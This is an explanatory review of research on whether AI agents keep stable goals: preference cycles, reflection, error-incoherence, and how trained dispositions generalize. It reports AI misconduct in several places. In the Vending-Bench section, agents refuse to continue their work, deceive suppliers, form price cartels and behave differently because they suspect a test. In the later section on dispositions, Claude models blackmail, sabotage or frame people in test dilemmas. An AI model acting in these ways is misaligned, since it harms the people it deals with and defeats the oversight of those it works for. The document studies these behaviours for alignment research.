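A model can say which of two outcomes is better without having to act on its answer. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) therefore made 20 models carry out whichever task they chose. In one experiment, the models chose which of two questions to answer, with most of the questions taken from Quora. Cycles again became rarer as models became more capable. However, several models strongly favored options in a particular position. Because the order was random, a model that always picked the first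 option would form cycles as often as one that chose at random. Cycles may therefore have become rarer partly because more capable models were less influenced by position.

The models also had similar preferences. They liked explaining concepts and disliked making ethical judgements or recommending products, and the rankings of question types by a typical pair of models had a correlation of 0.79. When a task was tedious, they more often chose the shorter version, and this tendency was stronger in more capable models. Wang and colleagues doubt that training objectives explain all these preferences, since developers often reward models for doing tedious work. An agent that examined its own goals might therefore find some that nobody intended, but the agreement between models suggests that these would not be arbitrary.

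Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) argue in *Incoherent Values?* that earlier work overstated how coherent models are. They took 100 outcomes from the 2025 study and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable, by changing the feature that made the outcome worth choosing. They then had models choose between each version and 30 fixed alternatives. If a model prefers an outcome to an alternative, it should also prefer an improved version of that outcome to the same alternative. A series of seven passed only if the model never chose a better version less often than a worse one.

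| Model | Series that passed, without reasoning | Series that passed, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

This is a strict test, since a series fails if it has even one small dip. If the seven results were in random order with no ties, only one series in 5,040 would pass, so all of these models' preferences have a lot of structure. But the full-sized GPT-5.4 did worse than the Mini version both with and without reasoning, which doesn't fit the idea that coherence simply increases with scale.

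The findings conflict less than they appear to. Random triplets from 500 varied outcomes mostly contain options that differ a lot in value, and a model can rank those consistently without having precise preferences. Neighbouring versions of one outcome are much closer in value. An agent undecided between two readings of its goal probably faces this harder kind of comparison.

An agent reflecting on its goals will be reasoning, so the gain from reasoning that Ajayi and colleagues found matters most here. It suggests that reflection makes preferences more consistent with one another. But they pooled answers to separate questions, so their result doesn't show whether two agents that each reasoned for a day would arrive at the same preferences.

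### One noisy ranking or several consistent ones

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) argue in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* that many models behave more like a group of people who each have a consistent ranking but disagree with one another than like one person who has a single ranking and sometimes makes mistakes. If a model's preference cycles came only from such mistakes, longer reflection might average out the mistakes, and most runs would recover the same ranking.

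A model's overall preferences can form a cycle even if each answer follows a consistent ranking. Suppose a model answers each question from one of three rankings, chosen at random with equal probability: X over Y over Z, Y over Z over X, or Z over X over Y. Two of the three put X above Y, two put Y above Z, and two put Z above X. In total, the model will therefore favour X over Y, Y over Z, and Z over X about 67% of the time each.

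The team tested the simpler explanation with a rule that must hold if a model's choices come from one ranking and every item has the same kind of random noise. If the model prefers A to B 60% of the time and B to C 70% of the time, it must prefer A to C at least 70% of the time. Seven open-weight models compared jokes, city populations, the half-lives of isotopes, and people whom a runaway car might kill, with 50 items in each set. Nearly all of them broke the rule by more than chance allows, even within a single prompt wording and order of options. GPT-OSS 20B, for instance, would sacrifice a male athlete before a male executive, the executive before an old woman, and the old woman before the athlete.

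The test doesn't rule out every account based on a single ranking. Mazeika and colleagues used a statistical model in which the values of some outcomes can be noisier than others, and such a model can break the rule without any cycle. If A is slightly but reliably better than B, and the value an agent places on C varies widely, the agent might prefer A to B 99% of the time, B to C 54% of the time and A to C only 58% of the time. These choices still fit the order A, B, C, whereas the choices about the athlete, the executive and the old woman don't fit any order.

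Chawla and colleagues then estimated how many rankings each model seemed to use, giving less weight to rare ones. On the runaway-car dilemmas, the estimate was 1.0 for Gemma 4 31B, 4.9 for DeepSeek-R1 14B and 2.6 for human raters. However, the estimate for OLMo 3 7B was also 4.9 on city populations, where only one ranking is correct. Some of the rankings may therefore reflect different ways of guessing rather than different values.

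The two explanations predict different things about a long run. If a model has several rankings and its early text makes one of them dominant, the agent may be perfectly consistent from then on. Its later choices would depend on which ranking it settled on, and no longer on the order in which it compared its aims. This would resemble the mixture of characters described earlier, in which each run ends up close to a single character. These studies did not test whether this happens, because they asked independent questions and did not follow a single run.

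### An early test of stepping back

The first experiments on this problem, in *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment* (Lucassen, Henry and colleagues, 2024), used GPT-3.5-turbo and several versions of GPT-4, all now long out of date. The paper describes an agent's plan as a stack, with its highest goal at the top and its current action at the bottom. From top to bottom, the coding agent's stack might be helping the developer, making the tests pass, replacing the library and editing a particular file. "Stepping back" means abandoning some of the lower items and planning again from a higher one.

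The team proposed that an agent should step back when planning again from some level, with everything it now knows, would change what it does next. If it steps back sooner, it wastes time working out the same plan again, and if it waits longer, it wastes time on a plan it was going to drop. The paper describes constant replanning of this kind as a brute-force way to eliminate path dependence. Replanning would work well in the library example, because an agent that planned again from "make the tests pass" might well choose a smaller repair.

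A fully general version of the rule is a problem because it also applies to the highest goal. Suppose the agent would give up helping the developer if it ever thought the matter through. A poor planner might never do so and would keep behaving well, whereas an agent that followed the rule perfectly would reconsider the goal and abandon it. Better planning would then cause the misalignment, but only if the highest goal was already unstable. Lucassen's team therefore tested for both conditions.

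To test stepping back, the researchers gave the models quadratic equations that don't factor neatly and told them to start by factoring, then switch to the quadratic formula if necessary. They marked where the model switched in each solution. They also interrupted the solution at regular intervals and asked the model whether it should switch. GPT-4 became more likely to answer yes shortly before it did switch, as the rule predicts. GPT-3.5-turbo showed no such pattern. However, the wording of the question made a considerable difference, and the researchers had no principled way to choose a wording.

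A second test measured planning under uncertainty. The models repeatedly chose among three slot machines with average payouts of 50, 100 and 150. GPT-3.5-turbo did worst, but no version of GPT-4 was consistently better than the others, so Lucassen and colleagues saw no clear trend with scale.

The third test checked for cycles in the models' preferences. The team drew 50 random sets of six cards from the card game Dominion and asked each model which card it preferred in every pair. GPT-4 had far fewer cycles than GPT-3.5-turbo. When shown a cycle in its own preferences and asked whether to keep it, GPT-4 chose to remove it every time, under all six wordings of the question, while GPT-3.5-turbo did not.

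The researchers took this as a sign that more capable models are readier to give up unstable preferences once they examine them. That may be true, but a card game is a weak test of it. Cards in Dominion are valuable because they help a player win, so a cycle in preferences among them is a mistake about how to win, and a model can correct it by working out which cards help more. An agent's highest goal doesn't serve a further goal that could show which preference was the mistake.

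Agreeing to remove a cycle also doesn't determine what replaces it. If an agent prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, it can remove the cycle by reversing any one of the three preferences. Reversing the first puts Y on top, reversing the second puts Z on top, and reversing the third puts X on top. GPT-4's perfect record doesn't show which of these rankings would result.

As of September 2025, Herd had found no other study that approached the question directly, and he noted that this one didn't examine reasoning about highest goals either. The later studies of cycles covered far more models, but they measured preferences without asking the models to revise them. A useful follow-up would show many copies of a model the same cycle and record which preference each copy reverses. If nearly all reversed the weakest one, we could predict the result from the original preferences. If the answers depended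 on which preference the copies read first, we would have found order dependence in a real model.

### Extrapolating what a person would want

The same problem arises for people. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposed that a very powerful AI should act on what humanity would want if we knew more, thought faster and were more the people we wished we were. In the simplest case, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B, so we can easily say that he really wants box B. It is much harder to say what he would want after years of learning and self-improvement, partly because he might become a different person depending on how those years went.

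Yudkowsky called this unpredictability "spread". He used "muddle" for self-contradiction, as when someone wouldn't want a banana if they got one, but would complain if they didn't. A third measure, "distance", is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as they are now.

The agent with three aims shows that muddle and spread can occur separately. Before it reflects, every copy has the same cycle, so each is muddled but the copies don't differ. Reflection replaces the muddle with spread, because each copy ends up with a single clear aim but different copies end up with different ones. A developer who interviewed only one copy would find it consistent and might wrongly conclude that the danger had passed.

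Yudkowsky thought that a person's wish to be better could make it either harder or easier to extrapolate what they would choose. Someone who is unsure what kind of person to become may be unsure about millions of later choices that depend on it. But someone who can't decide between Detroit and Salt Lake City might predictably move to Australia if they were nicer. Where the extrapolations diverge, he wanted an AI guided by them to keep options open and wait for people to decide. He also wanted it to trust warnings more readily than positive instructions, since ruling out a few bad futures requires less agreement than steering towards one particular future.

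*On the limits of idealized values* (Carlsmith, 2021) examines the view that what is valuable for a person is whatever an idealized version of them would value, for example a version with full information, vivid imagination and unlimited time to think. Carlsmith worries that the order in which the person learns things could affect their final values, even if they eventually learn everything. Someone who reads a certain novel before having a certain experience might end up with very different values than if they had the experience first.

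We might respond by picking the best order, but this requires a standard, and on this view there is no truth about value apart from the result of the process. The person's own opinion of the process doesn't settle the matter either. Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods but reliably turns altruists into egoists. An altruist would call its effect brainwashing before reading it and insight afterwards. Carlsmith considers such approval far too easy a test of a process, since brainwashing could also produce people who approve of it.

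An agent that endorses its new goals after reflection gives us little reassurance. Its endorsement shows that the goals are stable now, but the agent might have endorsed different goals just as firmly if it had considered the arguments in another order.

Carlsmith also takes seriously the hopeful possibility that most reasonable ways of reflecting lead to roughly the same conclusions. Even if they don't, there may be patterns in where they lead. For example, Carlsmith thinks it unlikely that many of his idealized selves would devote themselves to maximizing helium. Similarly, an aim that loses to every other aim can't be the last one left, whatever the order of comparison. We may be able to rule out many conclusions even if we can't predict which one an agent will reach.

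### Making values simpler

An agent reflecting on its goals may compare them and discard those that fare worse. It may also come to see its existing values as special cases of a simpler and broader one, a process the AI researcher Richard Ngo calls value systematization. His clearest human example is utilitarianism, which replaces many separate moral intuitions with the single aim of maximizing welfare. Scientists do something similar with beliefs when they explain many facts with one theory.

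This process can also diverge, because a set of values can have several simpler summaries. Suppose an agent asks before deleting files, respects users' privacy and reports its mistakes. It might summarize these habits as respecting what its users want or as avoiding blame. Both summaries fit most of what it has done, but they imply different actions when it makes a mistake that nobody will notice.

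Ngo describes a tradeoff between simplicity and what he calls conservatism, which means keeping one's existing values. A critic in the discussion of his proposal asked why a preference for simplicity should ever be strong enough to override those values. An agent that cares about two friends may find it useful to think about the whole economy, but it can do so for the friends' sake without starting to care about everyone. Ngo answers that the original values often don't determine what to do when they conflict, so an agent that wants definite answers in unfamiliar situations has a reason to look for a broader principle.

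Ngo doesn't expect AIs to go to extremes. Simple principles are useful to humans because our brains are short of both capacity and data. He thinks that early general-purpose AIs will need such principles less and may therefore be more conservative than people. This would reduce the risk of a sudden change in goals, although he still considers systematization hard to predict or detect.

### Regular and chaotic reflection

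Another contributor to these online discussions distinguishes two kinds of reflection. In regular reflection, an agent resolves its uncertainty about values much as a careful scientist resolves uncertainty about facts, and it reaches the same conclusion whichever route it takes. Bayesian updating works this way. If one argument triples the odds of a view and another halves them, the odds end up 1.5 times as high whichever argument comes first.

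In chaotic reflection, an agent has rules for revising its values, and perhaps rules for revising those rules, and the result depends on which it applies first. ("Chaotic" here doesn't imply that small differences grow exponentially, as it does in physics.) This can happen even if the agent's preferences contain no cycles. Suppose the coding agent gives speed a weight of 4, tidy code a weight of 3 and readable code a weight of 3. One of its rules merges aims that are nearly the same and adds their weights. The other keeps only the strongest aim. If the agent merges first, tidy and readable code become a single aim with a weight of 6, which beats speed. If it keeps only the strongest aim first, speed wins and there is nothing left to merge.

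The contributor believes that even a model that eventually reflects in the regular way will begin chaotically, so the point from which it starts regular reflection will already be an accident. Another participant replied that the agent need not be bound by this starting point, because it could reinterpret its earlier decisions once it understood more. That would work if the agent had kept a record of its original aims and how it chose between them. If it recorded only that the goal is speed, it may have no reason to suspect that clean code was ever an option.

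## Do diverging runs pursue different goals, or none?

When two runs of the same agent diverge, each may have settled on its own goal, or neither may have kept a goal for long. Sohl-Dickstein (2023) drew this contrast in an essay on the "hot mess theory" of AI misalignment. An AI could narrowly pursue the wrong goal, which the essay calls supercoherence, or it could act in ways that serve no consistent goal, as people often do. Which of these failures people expect will affect whether they look for signs of a plan or prepare for accidents.

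### Consistent and inconsistent mistakes

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a project from Anthropic's fellowship programme, turned this contrast into a measurement. They had a model attempt the same task many times and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far the model's average result is from the target. Variance is how widely individual attempts scatter around that average. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance, after adding up both over all the questions:

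error-incoherence = Σ variance / Σ error.

It is 0 if the model makes the same mistake every time, and 1 if the average result is right and all the error is scatter.

Suppose a coding agent passes a test in 80% of its runs. If a pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0, the average is 0.8 and the target is 1, so bias² is 0.2² = 0.04. The variance is 0.8 · 0.2 = 0.16. The total error is their sum, 0.20, and error-incoherence is 0.16/0.20 = 80%, the same as the pass rate. This holds for any pass rate p below 1, because the variance is p(1 − p) and the total error is 1 − p. Over a set of tests, error-incoherence is roughly the chance that a new run would pass a test that an earlier run failed.

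Bias has no meaning without a target, so the team mostly used tasks with a clear one.

| Task | What the model does | Target |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA and MMLU | Answers multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge | The correct option |
| SWE-bench | Fixes reported bugs in real software | Code that passes every unit test |
| Model-Written Evals | Answers questions about, for example, its own survival | The option labelled as safe |
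| Synthetic optimizer | Imitates, step by step, a program that searches for the lowest point of a function | The lowest point |

The main models were Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025. For the synthetic task, the team trained its own small models. It collected at least 30 samples per question for the language-model tasks. On GPQA and MMLU, it used ten different sets of example questions in the prompt and took three samples with each, so some of the variance there comes from the prompt rather than from anything that happened during the run.

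### Longer reasoning, larger models

In the clearest result, Hägele and colleagues sorted questions by how long the models reasoned about them and found that error-incoherence rose with length for every model and kind of task. It also rose with the number of actions on SWE-bench and the number of steps in the synthetic task.

Models reason longer about harder questions, so difficulty could explain this pattern. The team therefore also compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question, split at the median length. The longer attempts had much higher error-incoherence but about the same accuracy.

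This comparison controls for question difficulty but doesn't show that longer reasoning causes the scatter. An early mistake could both lengthen a run and lead it to an unusual answer. Some questions may also have several wrong answers that seem plausible only after a long argument, so longer attempts at them would scatter more regardless of the model.

Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors on MMLU questions at every difficulty level. On easy questions, the remaining errors also became more consistent, but on the hardest ones error-incoherence stayed level or rose, though the trend was noisy. Bias fell at a similar rate at every level, while variance fell much more slowly on hard questions. Gemma 3 showed similar results, but Llama 3 did not show the rise on the hardest MMLU questions.

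In the synthetic task, bias fell much faster than variance as models grew from about 47,000 to 5 million parameters. The larger models were better at learning where the lowest point was than at reaching it reliably. In this small experiment, the models acquired the right goal before they became skilled optimizers, which is the reverse of the order some people fear in AI. But every training example pointed towards the same goal, so the models had little opportunity to learn a different one.

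Averaging several answers reduces error-incoherence. In a test with 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question, averaging over E answers divided the variance by E and left the bias unchanged. If bias² and variance are both 0.1, averaging ten answers cuts the variance to 0.01 and error-incoherence from 50% to 9%. An agent can't easily do this with its actions, because actions such as sending an email can't be averaged.

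Larger reasoning budgets, which let a model think longer before answering, slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. This reduction was much smaller than the difference in error-incoherence between naturally short and naturally long attempts. Hägele and colleagues suspect that a larger budget gives models more chance to backtrack and correct mistakes.

### Objections to the measure

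The paper concludes that advanced AIs will probably fail in inconsistent ways that don't correspond to any stable goal. RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, objected that this conclusion relies on the everyday meaning of "incoherent", which the paper's measure doesn't capture. By that measure, a broken model that always gives the same wrong answer is perfectly coherent, while a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 is almost entirely incoherent, even though it hardly ever errs and could be extremely good at pursuing a goal.

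One of the paper's authors replied that this second model would still be the better one to have, because any goal it pursued that it wasn't trained for would vary between copies and over time. Another author conceded that the word "coherence" had caused confusion, suggested "cross-sample error-consistency", and said that they had not studied whether errors within a single transcript are consistent. The measurements therefore support the claim about copies much better than the claim about time. The team has since revised its blog post, and the paper now uses the term "error-incoherence".

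RobertM also thought the abstract overstated the results on model size. Larger Gemma 3 models, for example, had lower error-incoherence on four of five groups of questions. The authors answered that two of their three kinds of evidence linked greater intelligence to greater error-incoherence. One was a survey in which five people ranked 60 animals, people, organizations and AI models by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. The survey measures people's opinions of things like Google or a thermostat rather than how models fail. The revised post fairly calls the relationship with intelligence "inconsistent".

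Hägele and colleagues argue that a language model is a dynamical system, and that almost no possible dynamical systems optimize a fixed goal. RobertM replies that almost none write grammatical English either, yet training produces ones that do. One of the paper's authors agrees that every useful property takes work to produce. But this author argues that companies work hard to reduce a model's total error while putting no meaningful pressure on how it divides into bias and variance, so we have to measure that split in the error that remains.

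With pass-or-fail tests, more mistakes don't necessarily mean more error-incoherence. If the only change in the earlier example were that failures became twice as common, the pass rate would fall from 80% to 60%, and error-incoherence would fall with it. A rise on harder tasks means that the failures have become easier to fix by trying again. This is a real finding, although a commenter called the main result trivial because harder tasks produce more mistakes and therefore more variance.

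Another commenter argued that inconsistent failures are evidence against a capable planner with the wrong goal, because such a planner would know the best action and have no reason to pick another. But the best strategy is sometimes random. A perfect rock-paper-scissors player chooses each move a third of the time, so someone who measured only the moves would see variance, even though the player is trying to win.

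The commenter who defended the link also considered an agent that picks a goal at random and then pursues it. Such an agent seemed unstable to the commenter because it would have to remember its choice. If it forgot overnight, it might pick a different goal the next day and accomplish nothing. The objection is reasonable for an agent without memory, but a scaffold can provide that memory by feeding the agent its own notes.

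### Changing aims at every step or keeping one

Three hypothetical types of agent illustrate why scatter between runs is ambiguous. At each of 100 steps, an agent pursues either P, its assigned aim, or Q. "Switchers" choose between the two at every step, with equal probability. "Keepers" choose at the start and never change. "Drifters" also start with P or Q at random, but have a 1% chance of changing aims between consecutive steps.

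| | Switchers | Drifters | Keepers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of the aim at the last step (P = 1, Q = 0) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Standard deviation, between runs, of the share of steps serving P | 0.05 | 0.38 | 0.5 |
| Chance of the same aim at steps 1 and 2 | 50% | 99% | 100% |
| Chance of the same aim at steps 1 and 100 | 50% | 57% | 100% |

A researcher who records only one result per run, such as the aim at the last step, can't tell switchers, which have no lasting goal, from keepers, whose goal never changes. In each group, half the runs end on P, and error-incoherence is 50%.

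The share of steps that serve P separates the groups. A switcher's share is an average of 100 coin tosses, so its standard deviation is √(0.25/100) = 0.05. Nearly every switcher run therefore falls between 0.4 and 0.6. A keeper's share is either 0 or 1, which gives a standard deviation of 0.5.

However, error-incoherence calculated from these shares would be misleading. The target share is 1 and the average is 0.5 in both groups, so bias² is 0.25. The variance is 0.0025 for switchers, so their error-incoherence is 0.0025/0.2525, or about 1%. Keepers have a variance of 0.25, so their error-incoherence is 0.25/0.5, or 50%. Averaging within each run removes the switchers' noise, so they would look almost perfectly consistent even though they can't hold an aim for two steps in a row.

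Separating noise from goals that differ between runs requires measuring each run repeatedly and comparing the variation within runs with the variation between them. The measurements must also be far enough apart. If two checks are close together, a run whose goal drifts will look like one that keeps its goal, even though its goal at the first step is a poor predictor of its goal at the last.

Most findings in *The Hot Mess of AI* are based on one final result per attempt. In one example, which the researchers chose for its unusually high variance, Claude Sonnet 4 was asked a question about being disconnected and switched between the two possible answers in almost every sample. This doesn't show whether an agent that gave one of those answers early in a week of work would act on it for the rest of the week.

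### Running a vending machine

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) provides longer transcripts, from agents running a simulated vending machine. The agents started with $500, paid a daily fee of $2, and had tools for ordering stock by email, setting prices and directing a helper that filled the machine. Each model ran five times, for up to 2,000 messages per run. Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average of $2,218, compared with $844 for the one person who tried the task, but its worst run ended at $476.

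Many failures began with the same mistake. The supplier's email gave an expected delivery date, and the agent assumed on that morning that the goods had already arrived. Its helper then reported an error because the storage was empty. Waiting until later in the day would have solved the problem, but the runs went in very different directions:

- A Claude 3.5 Sonnet run declared the business closed. When the simulation kept charging the daily fee, the agent reported this to the FBI as a cybercrime, and it then refused reminder after reminder to continue.
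- A Claude 3.5 Haiku run, which had checked its storage only once, before the delivery, demanded a refund every day. Its deadlines for legal action shrank from 30 days to one second.
- In the worst o3-mini run, the agent first tried to find someone who could resolve the delivery problem. Later it began to write out its tool calls as ordinary text, so for about 1,300 messages nothing happened.

All three count as failures, but they aren't equally aimless. Haiku's emails are best explained by the goal of getting a refund, which nobody had assigned and which lasted for weeks of simulated time. The o3-mini agent kept saying it would move on to the next day, which was part of its assigned job, but it had lost the ability to do so. The final balance doesn't show this difference. *AutoVend* (2026) notes that final outcomes alone reveal little about why agents succeed or fail.

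A full context doesn't explain the breakdowns either. Backlund and Petersson found only a weak correlation (0.17) between the day the agent's context filled up and the day its sales stopped. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept selling for an average of 51 days after its context was full.

These models are now long out of date. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* extends the task to a simulated year, and Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* lists other changes, including hostile suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds. On the September 2026 leaderboard, GPT-6 Astra is at $15,515 ± $1,074 and Claude Opus 5 is at $11,182 ± $2,094. The two versions of the benchmark aren't directly comparable, but these results are much better than those from 2025, when the best model's worst run lost money.

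The misconduct of newer models also looks purposeful. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that all three models deceived suppliers. Opus 5.5 calculated fake price histories, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for, and Grok 4.7 hid duplicate shipments as a matter of written policy. These actions all serve profit, which the test rewards. Ruthless pursuit of that assigned goal explains them, so they aren't evidence of incoherence or of a new goal.

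Error-incoherence can mislead here, as an example from other business simulations shows. According to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, Claude Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 for Claude Opus 4.8. If the target is to form no cartel, the pass rate and the error-incoherence score are both 25% for Fable 5 and both 67% for Opus 4.8, so two thirds of Opus 4.8's error would count as incoherent. Yet forming a cartel takes planning and the cooperation of competitors, so an agent that formed one could evidently pursue a profitable plan.

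Claude Fable 5.2 did poorly for another reason. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) reported in November that the model recognized the simulation and remembered details from the paper about it. It treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a trap, placed only small orders, and came 12th. Its reasoning returned all year to whether this was a test, and that persistence looks more like a settled view of its situation than like noise.

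### Measuring variation at the right level

Runs of the same agent still differ a lot in other recent benchmarks. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), one model scored anywhere from 0 to 0.679 on the same office task, although the software started in an identical state each time. *AgentLens* (2026) ran a coding agent based on GLM-5.1 five times on 32 test cases. The agent passed 15 every time, failed one every time and gave mixed results on the other 16. It failed consistently on only one of the 17 cases it ever failed, as Hägele and colleagues would predict.

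*Business Arena* (2026) had each model run a simulated shop ten times. The choice of model explained 64.8% of the variation in final net worth, and the other 35.2% was between runs of the same model. Because each run contributes only its final net worth, we can't tell whether that 35.2% came from shops that each followed a different strategy throughout the simulation or from shops that made random decisions every day.

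A more informative analysis would first identify what a run was trying to do. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) partly does this by separating whether a run made a genuine attempt at its task from how well it scored if it did. An agent can finish without a genuine attempt, for example by running the wrong specialist model. Instead of this yes-or-no classification, researchers could sort runs by the project each one pursued, so that a refund campaign and a broken tool call no longer count as the same kind of failure.

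*Lexical Persistence Without Semantic Entrenchment in AI Agent Communities* (2026) measured the same agents repeatedly. It compared the content of posts over time by 4,020 AI agents on Moltbook, a social network for agents, and 15,188 users of PTT, a Taiwanese bulletin board. On both sites, about 47% of the variance was between accounts and the rest was within them. But the total variance was nearly six times as large among the AI agents, so individual agents were also far less stable over time than individual PTT users. The 47% share doesn't show this difference, just as error-incoherence doesn't show how often a model errs. Agents on Moltbook also have different owners and instructions, so the share doesn't measure how far copies of one agent diverge.

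To test objectives, researchers could restart copies of a run from several widely spaced points, as in the test proposed earlier for the library note, and make each copy choose between P and Q. Comparing the choices within each run and between runs would show whether the agents were switchers, drifters or keepers. None of the studies described here does this, though the stock-trading experiments followed investments over time and found large differences between runs.

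### Accidents or many different goals

In their revised blog post, Hägele and colleagues compare the likely failures of advanced AI to industrial accidents. They imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted reading French poetry, and the plant melts down. The example leaves open whether the AI's objective has changed. An AI that glances at a poem and then misreads a gauge has had an accident, but one that reads poetry for hours while ignoring alarms has adopted another objective by the definition used here.

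Whether an agent keeps one goal or switches between goals matters most for harms that take many steps. Suppose goal Q is harmful and requires ten consecutive steps. An agent that chooses at random between Q and another goal at every step has about a 1 in 1,000 chance (0.5¹⁰) of completing Q in any given ten steps. An agent that chooses once at random and keeps its goal has a 1 in 2 chance. Agents without stable goals can still do great damage in a single step, for example by deleting a database, but they are unlikely to hide the deletion for a month.

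If failures are mostly accidents, the usual engineering precautions should work well: backups, limits on irreversible actions, and a second attempt or a second agent to check the result. If each run can acquire its own lasting goal, someone also has to monitor individual runs, because the average over many runs may look harmless. Asking the same agent to check its own work wouldn't help much, because its goal would also influence the check. An independent run might catch the problem if most runs keep the assigned goal.

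Agents with many different goals would still be less dangerous in one respect than copies that all share one wrong goal. If their goals conflict, they would have less reason to cooperate against the people supervising them, and might report one another.

Hägele and colleagues also warn about mistakes in the training objective. They divide bias into the model's deviation from what training rewarded and that reward's deviation from what developers intended. As models improve, variance and the first kind of deviation should shrink, and a badly chosen reward would then account for most of the remaining error. They recommend more work on reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward in ways its developers didn't intend. The deceptive vending agents fit this concern better than they fit the hot mess explanation or the idea that each run has a separate goal.

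If developers restart a failed run from the original prompt, a keeper that had chosen Q may now choose P, but it would probably return to Q if they restarted it from its own notes. Either restart would help a switcher equally.

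## How far do trained dispositions carry over to new situations?

A developer would like an agent never to adopt certain goals, however the run goes. A trained disposition could ensure this if it held in every context the agent might enter. Suppose the coding agent always asks before taking on work that nobody assigned. It will then ask before starting the migration, whatever theory about outdated libraries its notes contain, so the developer doesn't have to predict the notes.

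Such a disposition could even be slightly unreliable. Suppose that in every possible context, the agent's next step has at most a one-in-a-million chance of violating it. An agent that takes one step a minute for two weeks takes 20,160 steps, so its chance of ever violating the disposition is at most 20,160/1,000,000, or about 2%. This limit holds whatever path the agent takes, because the one-in-a-million limit applies to every step in every context.

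This reasoning fails if the limit holds only in contexts similar to those in training. If one step in 10,000 leads to a context where the disposition is missing, the agent will enter about two such contexts in two weeks. It can record the decisions it makes there in its notes, and these can affect every later step. An agent can also create such contexts by reasoning about cases its training never covered.

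Even if a disposition holds in every situation, it rules out only the goals that conflict with it. For example, an agent that never deletes a file without asking can still replace a library in every file.

In *How we measure alignment*, OpenAI acknowledges that exhaustive testing is impossible and treats how well its measurements generalize to unfamiliar situations as a central question. The hardest situations to test are those where an AI could succeed in going rogue, which Carlsmith (2025) calls "dangerous inputs" in *Giving AIs safe motivations*. Developers cannot safely let an AI try, so they depend on good behaviour carrying over from safer situations.

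### From giving advice to refusing blackmail

The safety training of Anthropic's Claude 4 models didn't carry over to tests in which they acted as agents. Most of that training consisted of chats without tools. In the tests, Claude Opus 4 used blackmail up to 96% of the time, according to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), the full report on the same work, concludes that training had left a gap rather than accidentally rewarded such behaviour, and that the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining, probably including science fiction about badly behaved AIs. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, though the rate was still high under its own name.

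To close the gap, the team trained copies of Sonnet 4 on different sets of examples, then measured how often each copy misbehaved in three fictional dilemmas that gave it a reason to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Sonnet 4 finished pretraining before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario, so its pretraining data couldn't have included the published scenario.

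| Extra training | Amount of text (tokens) | Average rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Behaving well in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with reasoning about values | About 30 million | 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advising users who face a dilemma | 3 million | About 1% |

The training behind the 15% figure barely helped, even though every example showed an assistant behaving well in a dilemma much like the test. Training worked much better when the assistant in the examples also explained its choice in terms of its values. To get these explanations, the team added instructions to the prompt when generating the examples, then removed the instructions before training.

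The advice examples worked just as well with a small fraction of the text, even though in them the user faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice. In one, a security architect for a power grid asks how much of the network the automatic defences should be allowed to disrupt without human approval. The assistant analyses the problem but leaves the limit to the people responsible for the grid. Claude had rewritten each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should act and why. Without this rewriting, the misbehaviour rate was 19%, so the quality of the answers mattered far more than their subject.

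Training on dilemmas like the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits, which cover a wider range of situations. The copy trained on advice did best overall in those audits. Released models show a similar pattern. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas like the test, and it almost never blackmailed anyone. But in situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had not trained on such dilemmas.

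An online proposal, *Broadening the training set for alignment*, recommends training models directly on important decisions, such as whether to evade human control and how to think about their own goals. A commenter objected that Anthropic seemed to have tried this with Sonnet 4.5, and that the model had become more aware of being tested. The author conceded the point and called it bad news. A low rate of blackmail may therefore be partly due to the model recognizing the dilemma as a test.

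The advice result is more encouraging, but the advice was closer to the test than it may appear. Although a chat and an agent's work are very different in form, in both someone could reach a reasonable goal by breaking rules or evading oversight. The team also generated the advice examples from a summary of the behaviour it was worried about, a willingness to take extreme action to advance one's own interests. And it compared many training sets on the same dilemmas, which favours sets that happen to suit those dilemmas. The audits are better evidence of carry-over, though they also cover a limited number of situations.

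### Why carry-over is hard to predict

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs, none of them aimed at the blackmail scenario. In one experiment, this lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In another, small Claude models that began reinforcement learning better behaved because of such documents remained better behaved than the others throughout it.

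OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports less success with a similar method. A model trained on documents about misaligned AIs behaved worse in situations close to those documents, but the effect tended to disappear once the model had learned to reason. On more realistic chat and agent tests, a model trained on documents about well-behaved AIs scored about the same as one trained on documents about misaligned AIs. The two companies used different models, documents and later training, and any of these could explain why the effect lasted in only one case.

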